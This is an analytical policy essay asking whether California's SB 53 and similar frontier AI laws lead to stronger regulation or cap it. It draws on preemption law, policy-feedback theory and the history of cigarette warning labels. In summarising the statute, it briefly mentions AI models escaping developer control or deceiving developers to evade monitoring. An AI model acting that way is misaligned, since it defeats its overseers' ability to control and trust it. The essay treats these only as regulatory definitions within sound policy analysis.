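# Do first AI safety laws lead to stronger regulation or become its upper limit?

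## What it means for a first law to ratchet or to become a ceiling

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, making California the first American state with a law specifically on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A frontier AI transparency law requires the developers of these models to publish how they guard against grave dangers and to tell the government when something goes seriously wrong.

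Much of the argument over these laws is about what comes after them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, and supporters regard it as a critical first step. Critics suspect that no second step will come, because legislators may consider the matter dealt with or Congress may respond with a federal law that forbids states to go further. Some opponents of regulation fear instead that a modest law will expand.

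A first law is a ratchet if it makes later, stronger rules more likely than they would have been without it. It is a ceiling if it makes stronger rules less likely, either by legally barring them or by removing the will to pass them. Unlike a mechanical ratchet, which turns only one way, a first law can raise the odds of stronger rules and still end in repeal.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was much stricter. In 2024 both chambers of the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. It applied to models that needed more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a later staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill's provisions. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut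 the whole system down. Before release they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and they could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance. A new Board of Frontier Models could have changed by regulation which models the law covered. If a model caused deaths, injuries or thefts, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence.

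Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His veto message (Newsom, 2024) objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He remained open to regulation, writing that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Senator Scott Wiener replied that the companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable and that the veto left them with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

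Newsom's point about false security, that a law can reassure people more than it protects them, is an argument about ceilings. He made it against a strong bill, but it applies at least as well to the weaker one he signed a year later.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley. It published its report in June 2025, and Wiener drew on the recommendations for SB 53. In September he weakened the bill further. The committee's analysis, which calls the result "very light-touch", lists the changes as concessions to opponents. Wiener dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. He also gave up the attorney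 general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted amendments, and called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

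### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates two classes of company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

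| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Before or at release |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery |
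| Alert a suitable authority to an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours |
| Send the Office summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for models in internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies |

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Each company sets its own thresholds and writes its own rules, and the state can penalise it for breaking them. The company can also change its rules if it publishes the new version with a justification.

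All of this concerns catastrophic risk, narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

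Developers may not make materially false statements about these risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They also may not retaliate against employees in safety roles who report dangers or violations. Incident reports stay out of public records. From January 2027, the Office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of them, and another state department must advise each year on whether the law's definitions need updating. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

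*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this a mistake. The reason may be the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in to a computer system will usually cause neither. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The committee's analysis lists limiting some incident categories to actual harm among the September concessions.

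### Federal floors and ceilings

Whether California can go further depends partly on the federal government. Congress and the states can regulate many of the same subjects, but where their laws conflict, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives precedence to the federal one, which is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, distinguishes express preemption, where a federal law explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer the displacement from the law's structure and purpose. Courts may infer it because federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves the states no room, because a company cannot obey both laws, or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. Congress's aim may have been to cap regulation of a product, so a federal law can set an upper limit on state law without a clause that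 says so. Congress can also write a savings clause, which shields certain state laws, and some of these clauses expressly preserve state rules that protect consumers better than the federal ones do.

Glicksman and Levy (2007), in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption by Federal Environmental Regulation*, distinguish floor preemption, where the federal rule is a minimum and states may demand more, from ceiling preemption, where they may not. The Clean Water Act sets a floor. ChangeLab Solutions explains that it displaces state pollution standards that are laxer than the federal one but leaves more protective standards in place. If Congress required AI developers to report incidents within 15 days, a state with a three-day deadline could keep it under a floor but not under a ceiling.

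*Asymmetrical Regulation* (Buzbee, 2007) argues that federal floors and ceilings carry different risks. A floor leaves other governments and the courts free to add to the federal rule, so they can correct mistakes in it. A ceiling leaves the whole decision to one institution at one time, so regulation can freeze if that institution has poor information, falls under the influence of the industry it regulates, or never returns to the subject. Defenders of ceilings reply that they want a single settled rule because manufacturers can plan around it. Both points can be true, and how much the risk of freezing matters presumably depends on how fast the regulated technology changes.

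In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that Congress has typically supplied a federal rule when it has displaced state law on a new technology. They add that the Supreme Court does not let Congress bar state laws in a field unless a federal scheme regulates private conduct there. A ceiling on state AI laws would therefore normally be part of a federal AI law that imposes some duties of its own, and Congress has been weighing proposals since 2025. A modest state law could supply the model for those duties. Fu and Phillips-Robins suggested that federal AI regulation, and perhaps preemption, might begin with transparency rules.

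The history of car emissions rules shows how regulation can spread and also meet a ceiling. In the early 1960s California issued the country's first limits on vehicle exhaust. The car industry opposed them, then argued that California was a special case that other states need not follow. When New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits, manufacturers asked for a national standard. Congress authorised federal emissions rules in 1965 and overrode state rules in 1967, but let California alone seek a waiver. Emissions standards now covered the whole country, but the other 49 states had lost the power to set stricter ones.

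Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also voids any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The state's first AI safety law is therefore already a legal ceiling for California's cities and counties, although it has made a practical difference only if one of them would otherwise have adopted such a rule.

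### Four outcomes, and what "stronger" means

Four things can happen after a first law. In *tightening*, the same government or another one adopts a stronger rule. In a *standstill*, the law stays as it is and nobody seriously tries to strengthen it. When the next step is *barred or abandoned*, someone has a stronger rule ready, but a higher law forbids it or its backers give up. *Repeal* includes removing a law before it takes effect. Colorado moved towards repeal in 2025, when its legislature postponed a broad AI act it had passed the year before, while the governor who had signed it pressed for changes.

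A law's text stays the same whether nobody tried to strengthen it or an attempt was dropped. Telling the two cases apart requires looking for failed attempts, such as a bill that died in committee or a sponsor who withdrew. A year without amendments is also weak evidence that a law has become a ceiling if its first public reports are not yet due.

A law's strength has at least three parts: how many firms it covers, how much it requires of them, and how well the state enforces it. A law can be stronger than an earlier bill in one part and weaker in another. SB 53 dropped the $100 million training-cost test in SB 1047, so on paper a developer with a cheaper model above the computing threshold now has duties it would not have had under the earlier bill. But SB 53 leaves out the operators of large computing clusters, whom SB 1047 would have made check on their customers. It also requires much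 less of developers, with no audits and no ban on releasing dangerous models.

A law's penalties can apply to fewer companies than its duties do. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must report critical incidents, whatever its revenue, but the civil penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report these incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

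A law can also weaken without being amended. The Assembly committee noted that as training becomes more efficient, the computing needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm may fall. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations could then miss dangerous models. Saying that a law got stronger is therefore not very useful without specifying the measure.

### Sequence and cause

Let p₁ be the chance of strong rules by some date if a weak first law passes, and p₀ the chance if it does not. The weak law is a ratchet if p₁ is greater than p₀ and a ceiling if p₁ is smaller. Even if a strong law follows a weak one ten years later, the weak law may not have made the strong one more likely. We can observe only what happened after the weak law passed, so we have to use argument and comparison to estimate what would have happened without it.

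In a made-up federation of 100 states, a chemical accident has alarmed 50. Forty of the alarmed states and ten of the unconcerned ones pass a weak reporting law. Ten years later, some states require chemical plants to hold a licence, which is a much stronger rule. In this example, the reporting law has no influence on licensing. Half of the alarmed states and a tenth of the unconcerned ones adopt licensing, whether or not they passed the reporting law.

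| | Licensing in states with a reporting law | Licensing in states without one |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed states | 20 of 40 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Unconcerned states | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All states | 21 of 50 (42%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |

In every row above the bottom one, a weak law makes no difference to the chance of a strong law. In the bottom row, a strong law is more than twice as likely with a weak law as without one, but only because alarm produced both.

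If the reporting law instead reassures the alarmed states, so that 16 of the 40 go on to licensing rather than 20, the weak law is a ceiling because it prevents licensing in four states. Yet 17 of the 50 states with a reporting law (34%) still adopt licensing, compared with 18% of the other states. Strong laws can therefore follow weak ones in many states even when the weak laws hold them back.

The main alternative to a ratchet is that accidents or worsening problems, rather than the first law, lead to stronger regulation, and real cases give this explanation plenty of support. Fu and Phillips-Robins trace the creation of the federal aviation agency in 1958 to a series of fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft. They also list reactor accidents in Idaho in 1961 and Michigan in 1966 among the events that moved Congress to set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Car emissions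 laws have an obvious common cause too, since smog was worsening over Los Angeles before any of them passed. With AI, a new capability could have the same effect as an accident. A model that could break into well-defended computer systems would alarm legislators whether or not their state already had a transparency law.

The two explanations can also combine. If a reporting law brings an accident to light, it deserves some of the credit for the reaction. Whether a weak law counts as a ratchet also depends on what would have taken its place. SB 53 may look like a ratchet compared with no law at all, but perhaps not compared with a stricter bill that might have passed a year or two later.

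California's record since 2025 already raises the question of whether a first law leads to stronger regulation or becomes its upper limit. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed new bills on independent AI audits by mid-September 2026. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two audit laws. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-credentialed auditors, and AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI to join a registry from 2029. On 18 September, Newsom also ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting.

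That looks like a ratchet, one year after the first law, but it could have other causes. News of the OpenAI hack was circulating in the same weeks, and the demand for audits is older than SB 53. SB 1047 included audits in 2024, and so did SB 53 until Wiener removed them. Crediting the first law would require evidence that something it created, such as an incident report or a change in a company's position, won the audit bills support they would otherwise have lacked. The step also adds little to developers' duties, since neither audit law requires them to undergo an audit.

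## How a law changes the politics that follow it

Political scientists have a theory about how a first law can win support for later ones. In a 1935 book on the American tariff, E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". For decades afterward, most political scientists treated laws as the result of political forces and seldom as one of their causes. In the 1980s a group of scholars took up his idea and called it policy feedback, meaning the effect of an enacted policy on the interests, beliefs and institutions that shape later policy.

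*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) groups the field's claims about how laws change later politics under two mechanisms. Resource effects come from what a law provides, such as money, authority or access to officials, and from what it gives people an incentive to do. Interpretive effects come from what people learn from a law, including what they come to see as their own interests. Both mechanisms can affect officials, organised groups and the general public.

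| | Officials | Organised groups | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource effects | New staff and skills | Payments worth defending, funding, access, openings for new organisations | Commitments that are costly to undo |
| Interpretive effects | Lessons from earlier policies | Lessons, and signs of who gains or loses | Whether people notice a result and trace it to the government |

### Who gains money or jobs

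Interest groups often form after a law that benefits them passes. When Congress first made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised to demand more. The law had created a group that would lose from repeal and gain from expansion.

A government benefit alone does not produce a lobby, because a veteran who never joins a veterans' group gets the same pension as one who pays dues. Some policies give people a separate reason to join, often by accident. Medicare left gaps in coverage, and AARP, now the main lobby for older Americans, sold insurance to fill them. People who joined for the insurance added to AARP's political influence. In Sweden, the government put unions in charge of unemployment funds, which gave workers a personal reason to join a union.

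Laws can also lead their opponents to organise. Pierson cites an example from the political scientist David Vogel: in the early 1970s, Congress passed regulatory laws that covered many industries at once, and executives who had seen little in common with one another discovered shared interests. They founded or revived organisations that represented business as a whole, including the Business Roundtable. A first law that alarms an industry may therefore leave it better prepared to fight a second one.

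Pierson expected these effects to be largest in fields with few established interest groups. Starting an organisation is expensive, so the groups that establish themselves early tend to last, and a small government action can determine which groups those are. State regulation of frontier AI is presumably such a field.

### What people and firms invest

People also make plans around a law, and those plans can make the law hard to change. Pierson calls this lock-in and borrows the idea from economic historians, who used it to explain why an inferior technology can stay in use once enough people have bought and learned it.

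Pierson's main example is pensions. American Social Security pays today's pensioners from the contributions of today's workers. If the country switched to private savings, one generation would have to pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. Pierson argues that this left Ronald Reagan unable to privatise the system. Margaret Thatcher faced a much smaller version of the problem because Britain's earnings-related scheme had not yet matured, and she moved a large part of retirement provision to the private sector.

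A developer that complies with SB 53 spends money on staff, a safety framework and a system for logging incidents. Repeal would not refund that money, so the company has less to gain from repeal than it had from defeating the bill. But this lock-in is weaker than the kind pensions create. A company can stop updating a safety framework at almost no cost, while a retired worker who loses a pension cannot go back and save for forty years. Lock-in also explains only why a rule stays in place, because a company may be content with the rule it has paid to meet and still fight a stricter one.

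### What the public learns

Pierson, drawing on the political scientist Douglas Arnold, holds that voters react to a policy only if they notice some outcome and can trace it both to the government and to someone they can credit or blame. For example, a manufacturer sees at once how a tariff helps its profits, while a shopper who dislikes a high price seldom thinks of trade policy. Benefits that are spread widely and arrive irregularly are especially easy to miss, and a safety law is an extreme case because its main benefit is that an accident does not happen.

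Officials and reformers also learn from laws, but they don't always draw the same lessons, so a law can make its own expansion more likely and related laws less likely. Civil War pensions led veterans to ask for more, but middle-class reformers saw them as a scandal of political patronage, and their reaction held back federal social spending until the 1930s.

Pierson wrote that convincing examples of feedback were easy to find, but that nobody had done the research to show how often it occurs and when. Later work has found that it occurs inconsistently. Jacobs and Mettler, in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, a study of opinion on the Affordable Care Act of 2010, argue that partisanship and distrust of government can cancel it out. A law about documents that AI companies publish will probably do much less to change public opinion directly than that act, which changed the health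 insurance of millions of people. But experiments on public support suggest that passing a law may still affect demand for more regulation.

### Laws that entrench themselves and laws that erode

Early research mostly concerned self-reinforcing feedback, in which a policy builds the support that keeps it in place. In 2015 the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver set out the opposite case, self-undermining feedback, in which a policy makes a major change of direction more likely. They described three ways this can happen. An organised group may suffer losses it did not foresee, politicians may use voters' dislike of losing what they have, or alternatives may appear that nobody had considered when the policy passed.

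European support for biofuels produced both kinds of feedback. At first the policy held together a coalition of farmers, fuel manufacturers and environmental groups. As its effects on land use and food prices became clearer, some members turned against it, and the European Union reduced its support without ending it.

A reform can also fade because nobody defends it. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* examines what happens after Congress passes reforms that help the general public but hurt narrow interests. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed or limited dozens of tax breaks and used the money to lower rates for millions of people. The coalition behind it then broke up, while industries that wanted special treatment kept lobbying. Over the next two decades, Congress created new tax breaks and the tax code grew more complicated again.

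Patashnik concludes that a reform lasts if it breaks up the old arrangement of power and gives new groups a stake in the new one. The order in which costs and benefits arrive also matters. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Sustaining Health Care Reform* describes his example of a 1988 expansion of Medicare, the federal health insurance for the elderly. Older people had to start paying before they received the benefits, and Congress repealed the law.

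Self-reinforcing and self-undermining feedback affect the fate of the law already in force, whereas a ratchet or a ceiling affects the chance of a stronger one. Self-reinforcing feedback therefore need not produce a ratchet, and self-undermining feedback need not produce a ceiling. Medicare became almost untouchable, yet, as Patashnik and Zelizer point out, it did not spread to other age groups as its sponsors had hoped. A weak law can also discredit itself and make room for a better one. SB 53 is a small example of how that might begin. Its failure to cover the hack involving OpenAI gave critics a specific gap to point to, and wider incident reporting was on Newsom's list within weeks.

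### Removing barriers one at a time

Supporters of a weak first law need it not only to last but also to remove an obstacle to the next one. The best-developed version of this argument comes from climate policy. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024), a post on an environmental law blog, says that the first steps are in some ways the hardest because they threaten powerful industries and no strong group yet exists to support them. It recommends designing early policy largely to build such groups and to win over groups that already exist.

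*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017), a working paper that became *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), names four barriers to strict climate policy. The policy may cost too much. The losers may be better organised than the winners. The government may lack expertise or legal authority. Other countries may do nothing while their industries take business from the regulated ones. In the paper's model, an early policy lowers the barrier that most limits regulation, and regulation can then become stricter until it meets the next barrier.

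They also say that a claim of this kind has to show that a barrier existed, exactly how the earlier policy helped to remove it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. German solar power nearly meets this standard. In 2000 solar electricity needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour. A law of that year guaranteed producers a price, which gave manufacturers a protected market where they could improve the technology. Costs fell steeply, and Germany raised its target from 20% renewable electricity by 2020 to at least 80% by 2050. The same law paid companies outside the old utilities, and they became a lobby for renewables. Germany was not solely responsible for the fall in costs, though, because by 2017 global markets were driving most of it.

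The lobby that a first law creates can later become an obstacle to a stronger one. Pahle and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy companies oppose a stricter carbon price because it would replace the subsidies their business depends on. Such a lobby wants more of what the first law gives it, which may not be what a stronger law would provide.

It is less clear whether sequencing works outside a few well-known cases. In *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (2022), Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of sequences leading towards carbon pricing. This is good evidence about the order in which countries adopt policies, but it does not show that early measures led to later ones, because growing worry about the climate could explain both.

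SB 53 does less than the German law to remove barriers to stronger regulation. The German law's guaranteed prices made solar panels cheaper, which made a higher target more practical. Mandatory audits of AI developers would require experienced auditors at a tolerable price, but SB 53 does little to train auditors or lower their fees because it does not require anyone to buy an audit. It does require companies to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives outside auditors something to check them against.

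### A ratchet as a cost

Climate researchers see a ratchet as an achievement, but the economist Robert Higgs used the word for a process he regretted. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) he argued that the American government expands suddenly in a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but not all the way back to the size it would have reached without the crisis. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, says this process left the government three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900, by conventional measures, and reduced economic liberty.

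According to the F. A. Hayek Program, a research programme in political economy, ideology plays a large part in Higgs's account. Beliefs at the time determine whether a crisis leads to new government powers, and the use of those powers then changes what people regard as normal. This is an interpretive effect in Pierson's sense. Critics object that the account assumes a particular view of what counts as government control of the economy and neglects other explanations for its growth.

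California passed SB 53 without waiting for a disaster, so the law fits the first half of the story badly. It fits the second half better, because a proposal to inspect AI developers may seem less of a departure once a state routinely receives reports from them. An opponent who expects later rules to do more harm than good therefore has a coherent reason to resist even a mild first law. Policy feedback doesn't show whether the opponent is right about those later rules, since it can entrench a bad rule as easily as a good one.

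### What the theory predicts for a transparency law

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on a few large companies and spreads its benefits across everyone an AI disaster might have harmed. Political economists have long expected such laws to have organised opponents and scattered supporters. The law pays no pensions or subsidies, so any constituency it creates should consist of people and firms whose work or competitive position depends on it: auditors, evaluators, agency staff and companies that already comply.

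*Auditors* are the most obvious group to benefit from a safety law and then lobby for a stronger one, but SB 53 does little for them because Wiener removed its audit requirement. The 2026 laws may do more. A state credential under SB 813 and a public registry under AB 1405 would create an identifiable profession with an interest in making audits compulsory. If that profession lobbies for a mandate in 2029, most of the credit will belong to the 2026 laws. SB 53 would deserve some credit if auditors had by then built a business on checking the frameworks it requires. If they had few such clients, or if the push for a mandate came from the same advocates who wanted audits in 2024, this part of the prediction would be wrong.

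*Evaluators* test models for dangerous abilities, usually before release. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they use outside evaluators, which may embarrass a company that uses none. This could bring evaluators some work and give them a reason to defend the law. But they also depend on developers for access to models, and often for income, so they have a reason not to campaign for rules their clients oppose. They are therefore likely to support regulation, but quietly. An evaluator publicly backing a strict bill that its main clients opposed would be evidence against this prediction.

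*Agency staff* seem even less likely to push for stronger regulation in the short run. Pierson expected a law to build specialised skills mainly where officials have to carry out intrusive and complex oversight. Receiving incident reports is neither intrusive nor complex, and the Office of Emergency Services has many other emergencies to deal with. Its staff may still come to want the power to ask follow-up questions, and if the office requested such powers within the first few years, this low expectation would be wrong.

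*Firms that already comply* have the most influence over whether SB 53 leads to stronger regulation, but they also have the most reason to make it the upper limit. Suppose that maintaining a framework costs $3 million a year, and that company A already has one while its rival B does not. A law requiring frameworks costs A nothing extra and B $3 million a year. If the next bill requires a $5 million audit that neither company has bought, it costs both the same, and A has no reason to support it. Compliant firms should therefore favour extending existing duties to more competitors and resist duties that none of them yet meets. They may also favour a federal law that applies the present duties nationwide and bars states from adding to them, much as carmakers came to want a national emissions standard.

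Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, so that support is not evidence of feedback. Evidence would be a change in what companies ask for after the law passed. The theory predicts, for example, that members of the trade groups that wanted the bill amended in 2025 would, after paying to comply, ask for the same duties to apply to smaller developers. If compliant developers instead campaign for audits or release conditions that none of them has adopted voluntarily, the prediction about firms is wrong, and they want stronger rules than predicted.

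The prediction as a whole would fail if a large group that earns no money from the law, such as a union federation or a parents' organisation, became its main defender because of something its members had received or learned through the law. It would also fail if California passed much stronger rules while all four candidates stayed silent or opposed them. SB 53 might still have helped in that case, such as by bringing an incident to light, but not by creating supporters with a stake in the law.

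If writing a framework makes developers more supportive of extending the rules, those just above the $500 million revenue threshold, who have had to write one, should become more supportive than those just below it, who have not. This is only a rough test, because too few developers are near the threshold for statistics, and those above it would gain from burdening smaller rivals even if complying had not changed their views. Comparing what individual developers tell legislators about the same proposal before and after they have had to comply will be more useful.

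## Cigarette warning labels from 1965 to the present

Tobacco is the longest-running American example of what can follow a weak first law. Congress required a health warning on cigarette packs in 1965. Since then the share of adults who smoke has fallen by almost three-quarters, but American packs still carry weaker warnings than those in almost any other rich country. The label law helped some later controls and blocked others, mostly through its preemption clause.

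### The rule that Congress replaced

In January 1964 a committee advising Surgeon General Luther Terry reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, responded that June with a rule requiring a warning on packs and in advertisements. It wanted the warning to state that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*.

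The rule never took effect. The tobacco industry first obtained a postponement and then persuaded Congress to override the FTC, according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. The U.S. Congress's *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965) required a much milder sentence on each pack: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." The Act barred states, cities and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs, with no end date. It also barred them, until 1 July 1969, from requiring a warning in advertisements.

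The Act let the companies advertise without warnings for at least four more years and print one label for the whole country. *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*, a review of warnings on several products, says that the companies lobbied for both the bar on state and local rules and the weaker wording. The label also helped them in court, where they could tell a jury that the smoker had known the risk. Industry documents show that multinational tobacco companies accepted vague warnings partly because they expected this kind of legal protection. Health groups denounced the Act as too weak, and a *New York Times* editorial called it "a shocking piece of special-interest legislation".

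The 1965 Act was plainly a ceiling compared with the FTC's rule, but the rule might not have survived even without the Act. The industry disputed the FTC's power to issue such rules, and Congress expressly declined to settle the question. A federal appeals court did not confirm the power until 1973. Tobacco companies would presumably have sued, which might have delayed warnings in advertisements for years or prevented them altogether.

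The 1969 expiry date made later controls more likely, as did the Act's requirement that the health department and the FTC report to Congress every year with recommendations for new laws.

### From a pack label to a broadcast ban

The next control came from a different agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In 1967 John Banzhaf, a lawyer, complained to the FCC about cigarette commercials on a New York television station. The FCC's fairness doctrine required broadcasters to present both sides of controversial public issues. The FCC ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials had to give significant time to the case against smoking, and health groups soon had free airtime across the country.

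Opponents of the ruling argued that the 1965 Act barred it. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1968, because the Act barred only requirements to include statements in cigarette advertisements and did not cover other people's messages. The Act neither helped nor blocked the ruling, but a broader clause would have blocked it.

Cigarette consumption per adult fell each year from 1967 to 1970. Taxes also rose in those years, so it is hard to say how much the messages contributed, but the messages probably threatened the industry more than the label did. In its 1967 report to Congress, the FTC concluded that the label had not affected consumption. *The effectiveness of anti-vaping health communication campaigns*, a literature review, reports that sales rose in the first two months after the label appeared. The FTC recommended naming specific diseases and stating nicotine content.

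Congress might have ignored this advice for longer without the expiry date. The FCC's *In the Matter of Amendment of Part* (February 1969) described the date as a point when Congress had intended to review the subject in light of experience. The FCC announced that it would propose a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising if Congress let the bar lapse. In May the FTC again proposed warnings in advertisements. States were also acting, and California's Senate voted that summer to ban all cigarette advertising.

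MTSU's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* records that the industry's spokesman, Joseph Cullman, then said companies would agree to end radio and television advertising by September 1970. EBSCO's account attributes this concession to the approaching expiry. The companies also benefited from leaving the air, because stations that stopped running cigarette commercials no longer had to run anti-smoking messages in reply. After the ban took effect in January 1971, both kinds of message largely disappeared, and consumption per adult rose again until 1973.

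The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which President Nixon signed in 1970, also strengthened the label. Packs now had to state that the surgeon general had determined that smoking "is dangerous to your health". But the warning named no disease, and the law again barred the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements, this time until mid-1971. In 1972, after that bar expired, the leading companies agreed with the FTC to print the pack warning in their advertisements. This gave the FTC roughly what it had wanted eight years earlier, in 1964, but with milder wording.

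The 1969 law left states with much less power over cigarette advertising than the 1965 law had. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009) compares the two preemption clauses. Under the 1965 clause, no "statement" about smoking and health could be required in advertising. The 1969 clause barred any state "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" concerning advertising or promotion, and it had no expiry date. Congress used the review that the first law had forced on it to tighten the federal rules and to stop states from going further.

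### What the courts read into the clause

Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker, sued three tobacco companies before dying of lung cancer in 1984. Her family continued the case, and in 1992 the Supreme Court considered in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* whether the federal label law barred it. The Court held that the law's 1965 wording stopped legislatures and agencies from requiring other warnings but did not bar lawsuits. A plurality read the 1969 wording more broadly, reasoning that a damages award can control a company's conduct as effectively as a regulation.

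From 1969 onwards, smokers could not sue on the ground that cigarette advertisements should have carried more or clearer warnings, or that cheerful advertising had undermined the official warning. They could still sue over fraud, broken promises about the product, or a conspiracy to hide the facts, because the duty not to deceive applies to every business, not just cigarette makers. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), the Court confirmed by five votes to four that smokers could sue on this basis over the marketing of "light" cigarettes.

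The clause also blocked new state regulation. Massachusetts had banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, and argued that the ban regulated the location of advertisements, not their claims about health. In *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001), the Court held that federal law barred the rule for cigarettes because the state's concern about children seeing the advertisements was a concern about smoking and health. States could still forbid sales to minors, restrict smoking in public places, and limit the size or location of advertisements if the same limits applied to all products.

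The Court also struck down Massachusetts's outdoor advertising rule for cigars and smokeless tobacco, which the federal cigarette law did not cover, on free speech grounds. The cigarette rule might therefore have failed even without the 1969 preemption clause.

The label law even limited the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which its text did not mention. In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine, and restricted their sale and marketing to young people. The Supreme Court rejected this claim in 2000 by five votes to four. The majority cited six laws on tobacco and health that Congress had passed since 1965, starting with the labelling act, as evidence that Congress had created a separate system that left no room for stronger regulation by the FDA.

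### The routes that stayed open

The clause covered warnings, advertising and promotion, so states that wanted to reduce smoking turned to other measures. They could tax cigarettes as heavily as they liked, and federal law gave them no reason to settle on a common rate. In 2024 New York charged $5.35 a pack and Missouri charged 17 cents.

States and cities also restricted where people could smoke. Minnesota passed a broad indoor smoking law in 1975, and California banned smoking in most workplaces in 1994. In the 1980s and 1990s, the tobacco industry tried to set new upper limits on regulation by persuading a number of state legislatures to pass weak smoking laws that stopped cities from adopting stricter ones. Many states later repealed the bans on stricter city laws or replaced the weak law with a strong one.

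The labelling law contributed to smoke-free laws through the regular reports to Congress it required, not through the label itself. Two of these, the surgeon general's reports of 1972 and 1986, described the dangers of secondhand smoke. They gave cities and states a reason to protect nonsmokers, whom warnings on packs would not reach. The government might well have published this research anyway, since it produced the 1964 report without any such requirement.

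Lawsuits over deception proved more powerful than anyone had reason to expect in 1969. In the 1990s states sued the cigarette companies over the cost of treating sick smokers, and many alleged that the industry had deceived the public. In the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, the main companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They immediately raised cigarette prices to help pay for it, so the settlement worked rather like a tax. They also agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising. Massachusetts thus got most of its cigarette billboards removed through the settlement, three years before the Supreme Court ruled in *Reilly* that the state could not remove them by regulation.

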